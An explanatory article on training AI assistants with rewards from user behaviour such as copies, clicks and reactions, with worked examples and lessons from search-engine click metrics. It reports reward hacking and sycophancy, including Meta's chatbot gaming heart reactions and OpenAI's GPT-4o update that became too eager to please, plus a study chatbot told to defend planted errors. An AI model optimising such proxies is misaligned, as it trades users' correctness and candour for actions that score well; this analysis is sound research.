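# Reward signals that track how actionable a response is rather than how good it is

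## How user behaviour becomes a training reward

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Meta AI and GitHub Copilot run on large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. That training alone doesn't make a good assistant, so developers train the model further on feedback about its answers. Traditionally, they paid people to judge the answers. They can also use the behaviour of ordinary users, who copy a paragraph, click a link, accept a line of code, tap a heart or ask again. A reward based on this behaviour favours answers that people do something with, so it can score a bad answer that is easy to paste above an excellent one that gives people nothing to do.

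### The training loop

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company gives the model a prompt, has it write responses, rates them with a set of reward signals, and updates the model to make it more likely to write the higher-rated ones. The model being trained is called the *policy*.

A training run produces far too many responses for people to rate, so developers use a *reward model* instead. They collect responses together with some sign of what people thought of each, and train a separate model to predict approval. Its score, which is only a prediction, serves as the reward during training. In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe these steps as the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and warn that a mistake in the reward model misguides everything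 after it.

That prediction is least reliable for text unlike anything in the reward model's own training data. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from its starting point, and look for the policy π that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big]\;-\;\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here x is a prompt, y is the policy's response to it, and r(x,y) is the reward. The reference model, π_ref, is usually a copy of the policy from before this stage of training. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D_KL, measures how differently the two models distribute probability over possible responses, and is zero when they match. The coefficient β sets how strongly training penalises this divergence.

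This KL penalty limits how far the policy moves in any direction. Under the policy that maximises the expression, each response's probability is its old probability times exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. When β is small, a modest advantage in reward makes a response much more frequent relative to others.

A policy can also raise its reward without helping the user, which researchers call *reward hacking*. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that when Meta trained a chatbot to win heart reactions, optimising too hard for that reward produced sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!". The wider principle is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a measure tends to stop measuring what it used to once people use it as a target.

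*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from Meta's character chatbots. A reward model trained on user traffic rated the twelfth version's responses higher than the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons. Successful versions had win rates between 50 and 65%. But in the live test, depth of engagement fell by 2.9%. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning.

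### Signals a product can log

*Explicit feedback* is an opinion that someone gives on request, such as a star rating or a choice between two answers side by side. *Implicit feedback* is a record of behaviour that the developer reads as approval without having asked the user for a rating. The distinction is not always clear. Thumbs buttons under an answer are explicit because they are a standing request for an opinion. Han and colleagues class the heart emoji as implicit, though a user has to press and hold a message to leave one.

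Users also give feedback in words, as Microsoft observed with its web Copilot. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) takes conversations where the user's second message complains about the first reply, and uses the content of the complaint to generate a better one.

The logs record less than the names of the signals suggest. In the usage reports that GitHub provides to Copilot's business customers, pressing the Copy button on a block of code counts as accepting it, as does inserting the code into a file. Selecting the same code and pressing Ctrl+C is not counted. An older set of reports, which GitHub closed in April 2026, had separate totals for copies and insertions in chat, according to GitHub's *REST API endpoints for Copilot metrics*. The current acceptance count adds them together.

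| Signal | What the log literally records |
|---|---|
| Copy | A press of the product's Copy button; keyboard copying may go uncounted |
| Click | The user opened a link or search result, and perhaps for how long |
| Accept | The user took a suggestion into a file or terminal |
| Reaction | The user attached an emoji or a thumb to one message |
| Regenerate | The user asked for another response to the same prompt |
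| Continue | The user sent another message within a set time (ten minutes, for Nie and colleagues) |
| Follow-up text | The words of the next message, from which software infers a mood or a complaint |
| Return | The user opened the product again the next day, week or month, with no tie to any single answer |

The user's next message may give a reason, but the other entries record only what the user did. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) discusses the generated summaries that search engines now place above their results. In ordinary search, spending more than thirty seconds on a page counts as a good sign for that page. Below a generated summary, a visit of that length produces the same log entry whether the summary failed and the user went looking elsewhere or the summary made the user curious about something further.

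### Why developers want behaviour, and what they say they use

Behavioural signals are attractive partly because they are easy to collect. Wang, Yang and colleagues point out that asking for a rating interrupts the user, whereas clicks and copies are logged automatically. Ratings are also scarce. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 1 to 3% of users leave feedback such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and earlier work suggesting that frequent requests for feedback can lower satisfaction.

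The better argument for training on user behaviour is that it reflects the opinions of the people who use the product. Paid annotators follow guidelines that researchers wrote, and Han and colleagues argue that the annotators' judgements may not match users' priorities. A user who pastes an answer into a work document has a real task and some stake in the result.

User behaviour carries information that the text of an answer lacks. Chang and colleagues recorded the mouse movements and gaze of 59 online workers as they questioned language models and judged the replies. Reward models that saw only the text picked the preferred answer of a pair about 55% of the time, which is close to chance. A model that also used the behavioural traces reached 64%. However, these traces came from paid workers with calibrated webcams, and ordinary product logs are much cruder.

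A model's behaviour depends on which signal it is trained on. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) trained chatbots on several implicit signals, and some of the resulting models beat the baseline in human and automatic judgements. Optimising for longer conversations could make a model controversial or unfriendly, while optimising for positive reactions made such behaviour rarer than in the baseline.

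A limited search found no public statement by a developer that it trains a general chat model on copy events. The search did not cover privacy policies, news reports or most laboratories' technical reports, so such a statement may exist.

The closest public statements concern signals other than copying. OpenAI has said that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. The company withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic (too eager to please), and said that user feedback had probably amplified the problem. Its account does not mention copies. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) gives less weight to time spent and clicks than to whether users leave having done what they came for, though the company also tracks how often they return. Meta has published its work on reactions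 and continued conversation. GitHub's copy counts come from usage reports, which do not show whether it trains on them. Coding tools are a separate case, since the code editor Cursor does train on the suggestions its users accept.

The closest research is by Wang, Yang and colleagues, who developed a method for training reward models on users' copying of answers. They simulated the copying in their experiments by taking three public datasets of rated answers and sampling which of the well-rated ones would have prompted an action from the user.

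### Five properties of an answer

An answer is *actionable* when it gives the user something to do immediately, such as text to paste, code to run, a link to click or steps to tick off. It is *acted on* when the user takes the action that the product logs. A *useful* answer meets the user's need. A *correct* answer makes accurate statements, and any code it contains works. A *candid* answer tells the user what is true and relevant even when it is unwelcome, including doubt, disagreement, "I don't know" and "don't do this". *Quality* is how correct, complete and helpful for the user's need a fully informed judge would find an answer, regardless of what the user did next.

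These properties often occur together, so they are easy to confuse. Suppose a user asks for a command to delete old log files from a full server.

| Response, and what the user does | Actionable | Acted on | Useful | Correct | Candid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A working command; the user types it out by hand | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| "Leave these files alone, the auditors need them" | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
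| An accurate explanation of log files, which the user already knew | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| A working command, with no warning that deletion is permanent; the user copies it | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| A command aimed at the wrong folder, with advice to test it first; the user copies it | yes | yes | no | no | yes |

No two columns match in every row. A log of copies would contain only the last two responses, and one omits a warning while the other is wrong. The log would not distinguish the advice about the auditors, which may have saved the user's job, from the explanation nobody needed, because it would contain neither.

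### The worry in four premises

The concern about rewards of this kind is an argument with four premises:

1. At equal quality, users act on some kinds of response more than on others.
2. A reward model trained on those actions learns the difference.
3. Training against that reward model shifts the policy towards the kinds that users act on.
4. The shift costs correctness or candour.

Later sections test each premise, mostly with evidence from related systems, because there is little direct public evidence on chat models trained on users' copy actions. An example with invented numbers shows how the first three premises fit together.

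A user wants to remove duplicate rows from a spreadsheet. One response offers a formula to paste, and another names the menu command that does the same job. Either would satisfy 90% of users, but they differ in *action propensity*, the probability that a satisfied user performs the logged action, which here is copying. Suppose it is 50% for the formula and 5% for the menu command, since few people copy the name of a menu. If only satisfied users copy, users copy the formula 45% of the time and the menu command 4.5% of the time.

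A reward model trained to predict copies should learn to score the two responses at about 0.45 and 0.045. Those are the true rates of copying, and the mistake is to read them as rates of approval. A developer can try to correct for propensity before training the reward model, as the method from Wang, Yang and colleagues is meant to do. If the correction worked, the argument's second premise would no longer hold.

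If the policy starts out equally likely to give either response and β is 0.2, the formula above multiplies the odds of the pasteable answer by about 7.6, so the policy ends up giving it 88% of the time. With β at 1, the share is 60%. Real training seldom relies on one reward, which weakens the third premise without refuting it. OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer among the factors in its rewards, and says that their relative weighting shapes the model's behaviour. How much a copy reward could change a model would depend on the other rewards used with it.

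Both responses solve the problem, and some users would prefer the formula, so nobody has lost anything yet. The first three premises can all hold in a product that serves its users well, and a developer could fairly say that people who ask for code should get code. Users are harmed when the more actionable answer is also the worse one, as when they needed a clarifying question, a warning or an admission of doubt and got a tidy block of text instead. Harm can also occur because people often copy an answer before they can tell whether it is right, so a broken command and a working one may receive the same reward. The fourth premise therefore depends on how often such cases arise and whether anything else in training penalises the bad answer when they do.

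## What a copy event says about an answer

Whether users copy an answer depends partly on what they think of it and partly on whether it is the sort of thing people copy. Wang, Yang and colleagues express this as an equation. For each response, Y* is 1 if the user is satisfied and 0 otherwise, and T is 1 if the user is inclined to act on a good answer and 0 otherwise. The log contains only their product:

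$$Y = Y^{*}\cdot T$$

A copy (Y = 1) therefore needs a user who is both satisfied and inclined to act. Over many users, the copy rate is

$$P(\text{copy}) = P(\text{satisfied})\times P(\text{acts}\mid\text{satisfied})$$

and the last term is the action propensity. Models of clicks on search results have a similar form. Developers observe only the copy rate, so they can't work back to satisfaction without knowing the propensity. A copy rate of 9% could belong to an answer that satisfies 90% of users, a tenth of whom copy it. It could equally belong to an answer that satisfies 10% of users, nine-tenths of whom copy it.

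### Satisfied users who leave no trace

In a hypothetical example, a user asks for a script that backs up the company database every night to the disk that stores it. Answer A is a code block containing the script. Answer B explains that the plan is flawed because a disk failure would destroy both the database and the backup.

Suppose A satisfies 60% of the people who ask, and half of those copy it. B satisfies 90%, but only a tenth of those copy it, perhaps to forward it to a colleague. The copy rates are then 30% for A and 9% for B. Some users would resent the correction, so 90% may be too high, but a lower figure would reduce B's copy rate further.

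Wang, Yang and colleagues sort users into four groups by whether they are satisfied and whether they are inclined to act. The table shows how 100 users of each answer would divide if dissatisfied users were as likely as satisfied ones to be inclined to copy.

| Group | Satisfied | Inclined to copy a good answer | What the log shows | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and active | yes | yes | a copy | 30 | 9 |
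| Positive and passive | yes | no | nothing | 30 | 81 |
| Negative and active | no | yes | nothing | 20 | 1 |
| Negative and passive | no | no | nothing | 20 | 9 |

Only the "negative and active" users, who would have copied a good answer, reject an answer by not copying it. In the log, they look the same as people who read the answer, learned what they needed and closed the window.

The simplest way to train a reward model on such a log is to label every copied response good and every other response bad. For B this would be wrong most of the time. Of the 91 people who didn't copy B, 81 were satisfied, or 89%. For A the figure is 30 out of 70, or 43%. In general, if s is the share of satisfied users and p is the propensity, the chance that a user who didn't copy was satisfied anyway is

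$$\frac{s(1-p)}{1-sp}$$

As p falls towards zero, this approaches s, and the absence of a copy becomes uninformative. When p is 1, this is zero, and every user who didn't copy was dissatisfied.

In simulations, Wang, Yang and colleagues compared the simple labelling with their own method, which estimates satisfaction and propensity separately. They measured how much of the variation in the true ratings each reward model explained. On one dataset, the model trained with the simple labelling explained about 65 percentage points less than theirs when only a tenth of satisfied users acted, and about 10 points less when nine-tenths did.

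### Training on the copy rate

Copy rates rank answers correctly when the answers have the same propensity. If a second backup script satisfies 80% of users and half of those users copy it, its copy rate is 0.40, which correctly places it above A at 0.30. The ranking can be wrong when a script is compared with an explanation. A gets more copies than B whenever the ratio of A's propensity to B's is larger than the ratio of B's satisfaction rate to A's. B satisfies 1.5 times as many users as A, but A gets more copies because its propensity is five times as high.

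A would lose to an explanation only if it were a very bad script. An explanation with a propensity of 0.1 can't have a copy rate above 0.10, even if it satisfies every user. A script with a propensity of 0.5 has a higher copy rate than that if it satisfies more than a fifth of its users.

Under the formula in the previous section, an answer's new share is proportional to its old share times exp(reward/β). Suppose the policy starts out giving A and B equally often, and β is 0.1. A's reward is 0.21 higher than B's, so training multiplies the odds of A by exp(2.1), or about 8.2. A's share rises to 89%, and average satisfaction falls from 75% to 63%. The overall copy rate rises from about 20% to 28%, so a team that judged the new model by its copy rate would see a large improvement.

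The next table repeats the calculation with other rewards, keeping β at 0.1.

| Reward | Reward for A | Reward for B | A's share after training | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | – | 50% | 75% |
| Copies, with propensities of 0.5 for A and 0.1 for B | 0.30 | 0.09 | 89% | 63% |
| Copies, with both propensities at 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 18% | 85% |
| Copies, with both propensities at 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 43% | 77% |
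| Satisfaction itself | 0.60 | 0.90 | 5% | 89% |

If the propensities are equal, the distortion disappears and training favours the better answer. The preference is weak when both propensities are low, because the two rewards are then close together. As in the spreadsheet example, a heavier KL penalty would weaken the distortion. With β at 1, unequal propensities raise A's share only to 55%.

Differences in propensity matter most between possible answers to the same prompt, because the policy can't choose which prompt it gets, and any bonus shared by every answer to a prompt cancels out when the formula rescales the probabilities. Wang, Yang and colleagues instead compare different kinds of conversation, noting that people copy good answers to factual questions into their notes but rarely copy anything from a casual conversation. A low propensity across a whole conversation would mainly weaken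 the copy reward there, as in the fourth row of the table, and leave other rewards to shape the answers.

However, a reward model learns from all these conversations together, so it could attribute to the answer a difference in copying that came from the prompt. For example, it could learn from programming questions that users copy code, and then score a code block highly for a prompt where an explanation would have been better.

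### Copying on Stack Overflow

In real copy logs, readers seem much more likely to copy some kinds of content than others. For two weeks in the spring of 2021, the programming question-and-answer site Stack Overflow (2021) recorded every copy its visitors made, including keyboard copies, and counted 40.6 million. Visitors copied from code blocks more than ten times as often as from the surrounding text.

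The site did not adjust that ratio for how much code and text each page contained, or for how many readers were satisfied. The code and text were usually parts of one answer, so a visitor might have relied on both and copied only the code. The ratio is good evidence of which part of an answer people copy, but weaker evidence of how they would treat an answer without code.

The site's data also give some evidence that copies track quality among posts of the same kind. Answers that the asker had accepted averaged about seven copies each, against five for other answers, and copies per post rose with the post's score from readers' votes. But these averages are per post, not per reader. Highly rated answers probably attract more visitors, which would raise their copy counts even if each visitor were no more likely to copy.

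Conciseness also seems to matter. The most copied answer with a negative score was at −2 and received 288 copies in the two weeks. Stack Overflow's analyst found that it looked like a shorter version of the accepted answer above it, which had a score of 29 and 493 copies.

### Copying without approval

The equation also assumes that dissatisfied users never copy. Wang, Yang and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation and mention accidental clicks. If q is the probability that a dissatisfied user copies, the copy rate becomes

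$$P(\text{copy}) = s\,p + (1-s)\,q$$

The copy rate rises by p − q points for every percentage point of extra satisfaction. If q is zero, this is the original equation. If q equals p, the copy rate doesn't depend on how good the answer is, and if q is larger than p, worse answers are copied more often.

Some people copy an answer because they distrust it. They paste a doubtful claim into a search engine to check it, or send an absurd one to a friend as a joke. There are no public figures on how often users of chat models do this, but programmers do something similar with the code suggestions that appear as they type. *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that programmers often accept a suggestion to see it with the editor's code styling and then promptly delete it, or accept it and check it later.

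A wrong command that someone pastes and runs is a more serious problem, because the user may be satisfied at the time. The copy is then an accurate sign of approval but not of correctness. The same formula applies if s is the share of commands that are correct, and p and q are the copy rates for correct and incorrect commands. When users can't tell correct commands from incorrect ones before running them, p equals q.

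*The Programmer's Assistant* (Ross, Martinez and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment in which 42 people at IBM used a code editor with a chat assistant that ran on Codex, an OpenAI model for code. Participants copied 66.3% of the model's code right after it appeared. They nearly always took the whole block, copying only part of it in 5.8% of cases. The editor could not run code, so they could not test it there before copying it.

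The 66.3% figure is now mainly of historical interest, since Codex was much weaker than current models. It also reflects the tool's design, because copying and pasting was the only way to move code from the chat into the editor, whereas many later tools insert or edit code directly. The researchers compared it with a 27% acceptance rate that others had reported for GitHub Copilot, and suggested that people took more code from the chat because they had asked for it.

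Mozannar and colleagues could compare copying with performance. They gave 243 programmers, mostly computer science students, 35 minutes to solve small coding tasks. Some worked alone, others got suggestions as they typed, and the rest had a chat window with one of four models. The chat groups copied code from 35.8% of the replies. This is much lower than the rate at IBM, but it is based on all replies, including those where the participant only wanted an explanation.

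Two of the chat models were a smaller and a larger version of CodeLlama. Participants with the larger version finished tasks about 23% faster on average, but they copied from 27% of its replies, against 29% for the smaller one. The groups had only about 25 to 35 people each, and the difference in copying was not statistically significant, so copy rates did not show which model was better. The larger model took about ten seconds to reply, twice as long as the smaller one, and one participant reported that it was sometimes faster to work from memory. The delay may therefore have reduced copying without making the answers worse.

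Across the whole study, copying and acceptance correlated with how helpful people found a model, but not reliably with how well they performed. A reward based on copies may therefore measure users' impressions fairly well but their results poorly.

The opposite error, where a user doesn't copy a good answer, is probably much more common. A user who asks for the boiling point of ethanol reads "78 °C" and moves on. Other behavioural signals may also miss good short answers. Chang and colleagues found that the mouse followed the reader's gaze closely on medium and long responses, where people had to scroll, but only weakly on short ones.

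OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* (2025) classifies 49% of consumer messages as "Asking", or requests for information or advice, and 40% as "Doing", where the user wants a finished product such as a draft, a plan or a program. The full working paper, as quoted in *Asking, Doing, or Expressing?*, found that "Asking" messages scored higher on both users' own feedback and an automatic measure of satisfaction. OpenAI did not measure copying, and people sometimes copy advice. But if "Doing" messages produce most of the copies, a copy reward would draw most of its information from the category that users rated lower.

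### Heavy copiers and planted errors

Frequent copying can also be a sign that the user isn't checking the answers. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked 77 participants from two universities to complete three tasks with a GPT-4 chatbot. They had instructed the chatbot to give plausible false information and defend it when challenged. A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pasting.

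In one task, participants ranked 15 items by usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert, once with the chatbot, which recommended a wrong order, and once without it. In another, they summarised a 700-word scientific article with the chatbot's help. The chatbot introduced 11 errors, such as saying that sneezing flushes out cells when the article said particulates. In a third, they planned a trip to Copenhagen, and the chatbot gave them 20 false details, including wrong admission prices and places that were not in the city. Each task had a 15-minute limit.

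The researchers defined overreliance as accepting the chatbot's errors. For the summary and the trip, they calculated the share of planted errors left in the finished work. For the survival quiz, they compared each participant's scores with and without the chatbot. They then cut the recordings into windows of 10 to 60 seconds, used software to group similar sequences of actions, and looked for groups in which overreliance was especially high or low.

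In trip planning, the groups with high overreliance typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often taking a whole paragraph and leaving it unedited. The groups with low overreliance copied and pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes revised the text afterward. In the summary task, high overreliance was associated with quick scrolling followed by one long copy or paste, and low overreliance with small edits at particular places. One participant who relied heavily on the chatbot described giving it the article, asking for a summary and finding the result basically consistent after a "rough review".

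In the survival quiz, participants entered their rankings by clicking on a form, so they didn't need to paste anything. Those with high overreliance switched between the chatbot and the form three or four times in ten seconds, looking up the chatbot's answer for each item. They adopted its ranking almost entirely, but a log of copy events would not have shown this.

These findings are correlations, and something else could explain them. Liu and colleagues point out that a 15-minute limit encourages quick decisions, so time pressure could lead people both to paste more and to check less. Low motivation could do the same. The measure of overreliance may also exaggerate the connection, because a person who pastes whole paragraphs includes more of the planted errors than one who pastes single sentences. The copy counts also include text that participants moved from the task page to the chatbot.

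The setting also differs from ordinary use. The experiment was low-stakes, the participants were mostly young, and GPT-4 is several generations old. The chatbot stuck to its errors when participants questioned it, which would have misled some careful users. The pattern of frequent copying comes only from the trip-planning task, and the paper gives the number of people it is based on as 32 in one place and 36 in another.

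The study compares people who copied a lot with people who copied less, and all of them received answers containing errors. No group had a truthful chatbot, so the study can't show whether users copy false answers less often than true ones, which is what a developer would most want to know. Its main implication for training is that if a developer counts every copy equally, frequent copiers have the most influence on the reward, and in the trip-planning task they let more errors through.

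Stack Overflow's figures are also consistent with experts copying less. The number of copies per user fell as users' reputation on the site rose, but the relationship was weak, and the company's analyst declined to draw a conclusion from it.

### The case for trusting copies

Despite these problems, copying has an advantage over a thumbs-up, because people have a stake in what they paste into their work and nothing depends on a thumbs-up. Few people would paste text they could see was bad, so q should be low.

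A copy is good evidence of an answer's quality when people can judge the answer by reading it. Someone who asks for a polite email to a landlord can tell whether the draft has the right tone and makes the right request, so if they copy it, they probably have good grounds for approving it. A copy is weaker evidence for a database command or a medical fact, because the user sees the consequences only after copying it. A user who later discovers a mistake can complain or delete the text, but the copy stays in the log as a success.

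Evidence from a related signal suggests that user behaviour reflects quality to some extent. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) examines logs from Asta, a set of AI tools that write reports for researchers. Users clicked on links at a rate of 5.5% in reports that a language model judged high-quality, compared with 3.8% in those it judged low-quality. They were also more likely to return to the product after a high-quality report (62.3%) than after a low-quality one (54.7%).

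These were clicks, not copies, and a language model's verdict is an imperfect measure of quality. The reports also came from one tool and had a similar form, conditions in which behaviour should rank answers best. Even so, users did not click more than nine in ten of the links in good reports, if the rate is read per link, and click rates for good and bad reports differed by less than two percentage points. The researchers conclude that quality is only one factor in users' behaviour.

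The user's stake also doesn't correct for satisfied users copying some kinds of answers more often than others. It is a reason to think that dissatisfied users rarely copy, but the backup example already assumed that they never do, and training on copies of the script still made the average user worse off. A developer could reasonably use copies to choose between two scripts or two drafts of an email, but would need other evidence of quality to choose between a script and a warning.

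Ease of use is arguably part of what makes an answer good, and some of the programmers in the study by Mozannar and colleagues would agree. One of the most common requests for the chat models was less explanation, and participants suggested that the models should "stick to code only" unless the user asked for more. For those users, a higher propensity partly reflects a better answer, and correcting for it completely would remove something they value. But another participant wanted the model to ask clarifying questions when a request was ambiguous. A copy reward would encourage the model to cut explanations, but it would also discourage clarifying questions, since they give the user nothing to paste.

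## What search engines and recommender systems learned from clicks

Companies that rank search results, videos and social media posts have learned from users' behaviour for about two decades. A click, like a copy, is evidence that someone acted on an item, but not of why they did or whether they were glad of it afterwards. Researchers have measured several ways that clicks fail to track quality, and companies have replaced clicks with other measures that also turned out to have faults.

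### The pull of the first result

People click on the first search result far more often than on the second. Either the first result is usually better, or people trust whatever the search engine puts at the top. In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) tried to separate these explanations by tracking the eyes of Cornell students as they used Google to answer ten questions, such as who discovered the first modern antibiotic.

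In the second part of the study, software altered the results pages before the students saw them. One group saw Google's own order, another saw the top two results swapped, and a third saw the whole page in reverse. None of the students suspected the changes. Separate judges ranked the results by how promising they looked.

The eye tracker showed that students looked at the top two results almost equally often, so they weren't simply overlooking the second. The table counts the searches in which the judges preferred one of the top two results and the student clicked only one of them.

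| Order on the page | Better result, according to the judges | Clicked only the first | Clicked only the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's order | First | 19 | 1 |
| Google's order | Second | 5 | 2 |
| Top two swapped | First | 15 | 1 |
| Top two swapped | Second | 10 | 7 |

When the second result was better, students still chose the first in 15 of 24 cases. The samples were small, but Glick, Richards and colleagues also found that a result's position, apart from its relevance, strongly affects how likely people are to click it.

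Joachims and colleagues call this *trust bias* because the students seemed to treat a high position as a recommendation from Google. Someone who trusts an assistant might copy its answer for a similar reason, though the study can't show that they do.

The students' clicks also depended on the other results on the page. When the order was reversed, they clicked less often (0.64 times per search, against 0.80), which suggests that their behaviour responded to quality. But they also clicked on worse results. Among clicks on the top five positions, the average rank given by the judges was 3.27, compared with 2.67 for the other two groups. A click may therefore mean only that a result was the best of a poor set.

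The researchers therefore used clicks as comparisons between results. If someone passes over the second result and clicks on the third, they have probably read both, so the click is evidence that the third is better than the second. In the first part of the study, preferences inferred this way agreed with the judges' preferences 80.8% of the time. Two judges agreed with each other 89.5% of the time, and guessing would have given 50%.

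Chat logs contain few such comparisons because an assistant usually shows one answer at a time. The nearest equivalent is when a user doesn't copy the first response, asks for another, and copies that one. An ordinary copy involves no such comparison, so it resembles the isolated clicks that Joachims and colleagues found hard to interpret.

Training on uncorrected clicks can also preserve an existing ranking. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Doc* describes an internal Google document about a measure that link position had distorted. For the query "currency conversion", the first link might be reasonable but no better than the second, and using the measure would have reinforced its lead. A Google engineer developed an adjustment to remove the effect of position.

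### Titles that attract clicks

Searchers choose a page from its title, its address and a short extract, so a result can attract clicks by looking relevant. In experiments on a commercial search engine, Yue, Roehrig and Patel (2010, *Beyond Position Bias*) found substantial evidence that people favoured results with more attractive titles, beyond what relevance would explain.

*Google on presentation bias in search* (2010), a blog post by glinden, a former member of Amazon's personalisation team, describes experiments on how bold words in titles and extracts changed click rates. Search engines bold words that match the query, and the experiments used this bolding as their measure of a result's attractiveness. The effect of bolding is harder to test than the effect of position, because a matching word is also a sign that the page is relevant. A fair test has to compare results of similar relevance.

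Bold text is only one such feature. In *The Influence of Caption Features on Clickthrough Patterns in Web Search*, Clarke, Agichtein and colleagues (2007) used a commercial search engine's logs to study how the text describing each result influenced clicks. They found that fairly simple features had an effect, including whether the description contained every word in the query and how readable it was.

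A code block in a chat answer can attract copies much as a bold title in search results attracts clicks. But a searcher clicks the title before seeing the page, while an assistant's user can see the whole code block before copying it, so some of the extra copies may reflect real convenience.

### Searchers who leave satisfied

Search companies used to treat a search without a click as a failure. But someone who searches for "1 USD in GBP" can read the exchange rate on the results page and leave. Li, Huffman and Tokuda (2009), in *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search*, called this *good abandonment* and tried to estimate how common it was at Google.

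Researchers sampled 3,600 queries from the United States, Japan and China after which users neither clicked nor searched again for 24 hours. They then judged whether an ideal results page could have met the likely need behind each query without a click. The share of queries for which it could ranged from 19.0% in Japan to 31.8% in the United States on computers, and from 32.3% in Japan to 54.8% in the United States on phones, where opening a page was slow and awkward in 2008.

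These figures are upper bounds, because an ideal page could have met needs that Google's actual page did not. When the researchers checked the actual pages, they judged that Google had clearly or possibly answered an average of 56% of these queries on computers and 70% on phones. Among the unanswered queries was one about the taxi fare from LaGuardia Airport. The page didn't give the fare, so the user probably left without an answer.

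The researchers were also guessing what people wanted. One of the researchers searched for "iupui" during a basketball game, which looks like an attempt to reach a university's website. He only wanted to know what the letters stood for, and the results page showed him. The study's rules would still have counted the search as a failure.

*Leaving So Soon?* (2012) used a survey about past searches and a second method that recorded people's reasons for leaving a search as they left. Satisfaction was a common reason, but one in five cases had nothing to do with satisfaction.

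Good abandonment happens when a searcher finds the answer on the results page and leaves without clicking, like the user who reads the boiling point of ethanol in a response and moves on. Li and colleagues pointed out that better extracts on the results page would let more people leave without clicking, so a company that counted every lost click as a failure would have a reason to keep its extracts vague.

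Searches for local businesses and short facts made up much of the potential good abandonment, in which the results page may have answered the query without a click. A query about how to pass a job interview did not qualify, because the answer needed more detail than a results page could hold. A missing click was therefore the weakest evidence of failure when a brief answer was enough.

### Clickbait and what replaced clicks

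The studies above concern honest results that got too many or too few clicks. When clicks bring an audience, publishers also have a reason to write misleading headlines. MediaPost's *Pinterest Shares Ranking Secrets* quotes two Pinterest employees who wrote that optimising only for engagement can bring up low-quality or even harmful content. The usual example of such content is clickbait.

YouTube changed its main measure in 2012, from clicks on videos to the time people spent watching them. Paul Covington, Jay Adams and Emre Sargin of Google gave the reason in their 2016 paper on YouTube's recommendation system: ranking by click-through rate often promotes deceptive videos that people don't finish. Their model still learned from clicks, but it weighted each click by the length of the viewing that followed. For a video shown N times and clicked k times, with viewing times T₁ to T_k, the model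 learned a score of

$$\frac{T_1+T_2+\dots+T_k}{N-k}$$

When clicks are rare, this is close to the average viewing time per showing. The invented figures below show what the change does and doesn't fix.

| Video | Click rate | Average viewing after a click | Viewing time per showing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading thumbnail | 10% | 20 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Accurately titled lecture | 4% | 300 seconds | 12 seconds |
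| One-minute repair tip | 8% | 60 seconds | 4.8 seconds |
| The same tip, eight minutes into a long video | 5% | 500 seconds | 25 seconds |

Ranking by clicks puts videos with misleading thumbnails first. Ranking by viewing time improves on this by moving them to the bottom, but it also favors videos that make people wait eight minutes for a one-minute tip. A short video can't get more viewing time than its own length, however useful it is. Rewarding responses for being copied puts a similar limit on explanations, because people rarely copy even good ones.

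Cristos Goodrow, an engineering executive at YouTube, wrote in 2021 that views fell by 20% as soon as the company started using watch time in its recommendations. A team that judged the change by views would have called it a failure. YouTube later began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, because people didn't always value what they spent time watching.

Facebook made similar changes. In 2014 it announced that it would look at how long people spent reading an article after clicking, and how many of them then discussed or shared it. If people clicked and came straight back, the headline had probably misled them. In 2016 it added a system that recognised clickbait headlines by their wording, for example when they withheld the fact the reader wanted.

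Reading time is a better sign of interest than a click, but like watch time, it favours longer items. Ranking by comments and shares favours posts that provoke people. After Facebook gave more weight to conversation between users in 2018, its own researchers warned that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage, as *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021.

Replacing the measure therefore helped with the fault the company had in mind, but the new measure rewarded something else. A developer who switched from counting copies to measuring conversation length would face the same risk, since a user may keep talking because the first answer was incomplete.

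### What Twitter's users said they wanted

By 2023, Twitter's ranking system predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a post, reposting it or staying on it for at least two minutes. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested whether the resulting rankings matched what users said they wanted.

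In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American users. A browser extension collected the first ten posts that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers gathered the ten most recent posts from accounts the person followed. Participants rated posts from both lists in a random order, saying what emotions each post expressed and provoked and whether they wanted to see posts like it. Because each person rated both lists, the comparison controls for differences between users and in whom they chose to follow.

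The table gives the difference in ratings between the algorithm's posts and the most recent ones. The unit is the standard deviation, which measures how much ratings normally vary.

| Outcome | Effect of Twitter's ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger in the post | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political posts | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side | −0.17 |
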